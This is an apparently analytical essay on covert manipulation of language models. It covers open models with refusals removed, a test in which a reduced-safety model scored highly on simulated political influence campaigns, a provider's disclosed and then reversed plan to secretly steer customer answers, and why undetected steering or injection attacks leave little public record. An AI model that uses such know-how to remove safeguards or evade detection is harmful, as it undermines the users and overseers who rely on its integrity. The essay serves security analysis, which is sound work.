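People modify the internals of popular open models to remove refusals and share the results publicly, usually with a word such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in the name because interested users search for those terms. The number of such models and downloads would indicate how easy the edit is and how many people want it, but not how well it escapes detection, because publishers announce the change and users choose the models for that reason. The relevant case for stealth is an edited model published under an innocent description.

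With closed models, an attacker first has to steal the weights or break into the servers. OpenAI encrypts the stored copies of Astra's weights and restricts who can use them. It introduced stricter controls after an incident involving its own models, then strengthened them because Astra can find and exploit security flaws. An outside attacker would face the same barriers.

One of Anthropic's tests gives a rough idea of what such an attacker might gain. Anthropic reduced the safety training in a version of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, and asked it to run two simulated political influence campaigns on social media, with simulated people as targets. This version achieved median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while the fully trained version refused both tasks. Anthropic produced the reduced-safety version through training rather than by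 steering the model or removing a refusal direction. The result therefore shows capabilities that refusals had blocked, but not how well an internal attack would recover them.

### Hidden interventions in Claude Fable 5

In Wang and Shu's scenario, the operator of a service secretly steers its answers. The closest known counterpart is a safeguard that Anthropic announced for its own model, Claude Fable 5, in the system card published on 9 June 2026. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness when customers used it to develop frontier language models. The possible methods included changing the prompt, adding steering vectors and fine-tuning a small set of weights. Anthropic would not tell customers when it did this.

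Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so a typical customer would probably never encounter it. Affected organisations could have encountered it often. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, at least 30% of their requests would have triggered it. They probably sent more than average, which would make the share smaller.

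People learned about the safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it, not because anyone detected it in the model's answers. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours, after a strongly negative reaction. Requests that triggered the classifier then went visibly to an older model.

This case shows that a major provider considered steering practical enough to include in a plan for a commercial service. It is limited evidence about steering, however, because Anthropic listed steering vectors as one of several methods, which doesn't establish that it steered any particular customer's request. The short period also gave customers little chance to detect the change themselves. And unlike an outside attacker, Anthropic already had the access it needed.

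Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should give customers guarantees about what happens while a model runs, as well as how they trained it. A published description of a model's intended behaviour can't reveal whether the operator, or an intruder who controlled the service, has changed a particular answer.

### The attacks missing from the record

A public record of attacks leaves out those that nobody detected and those that victims kept private:

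recorded attacks = actual attacks × share detected and disclosed

The number of known cases can't establish whether prompt injection, poisoning or internal manipulation is most common, because the share of attacks that are disclosed probably differs greatly between them. Ten recorded cases could come from 20 attacks if half were disclosed, or from 1,000 if 1% were. An injection on a public page can be found years later in an archive, while a vector added in a server's memory may leave nothing to find once the program stops.

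Few steering attacks are known. Steering may be so hard to detect that victims miss it, or so hard to carry out on other people's systems that it rarely happens. The record of known attacks alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Surveys such as Google's reduce this bias because they examine a large collection of pages whether or not anyone has complained. They still miss injections whose wording the search wasn't designed to match, probably including the most carefully hidden ones. A comparable survey of steering would need access to the activations or software of many running services, chosen regardless of whether anyone suspected an intrusion.
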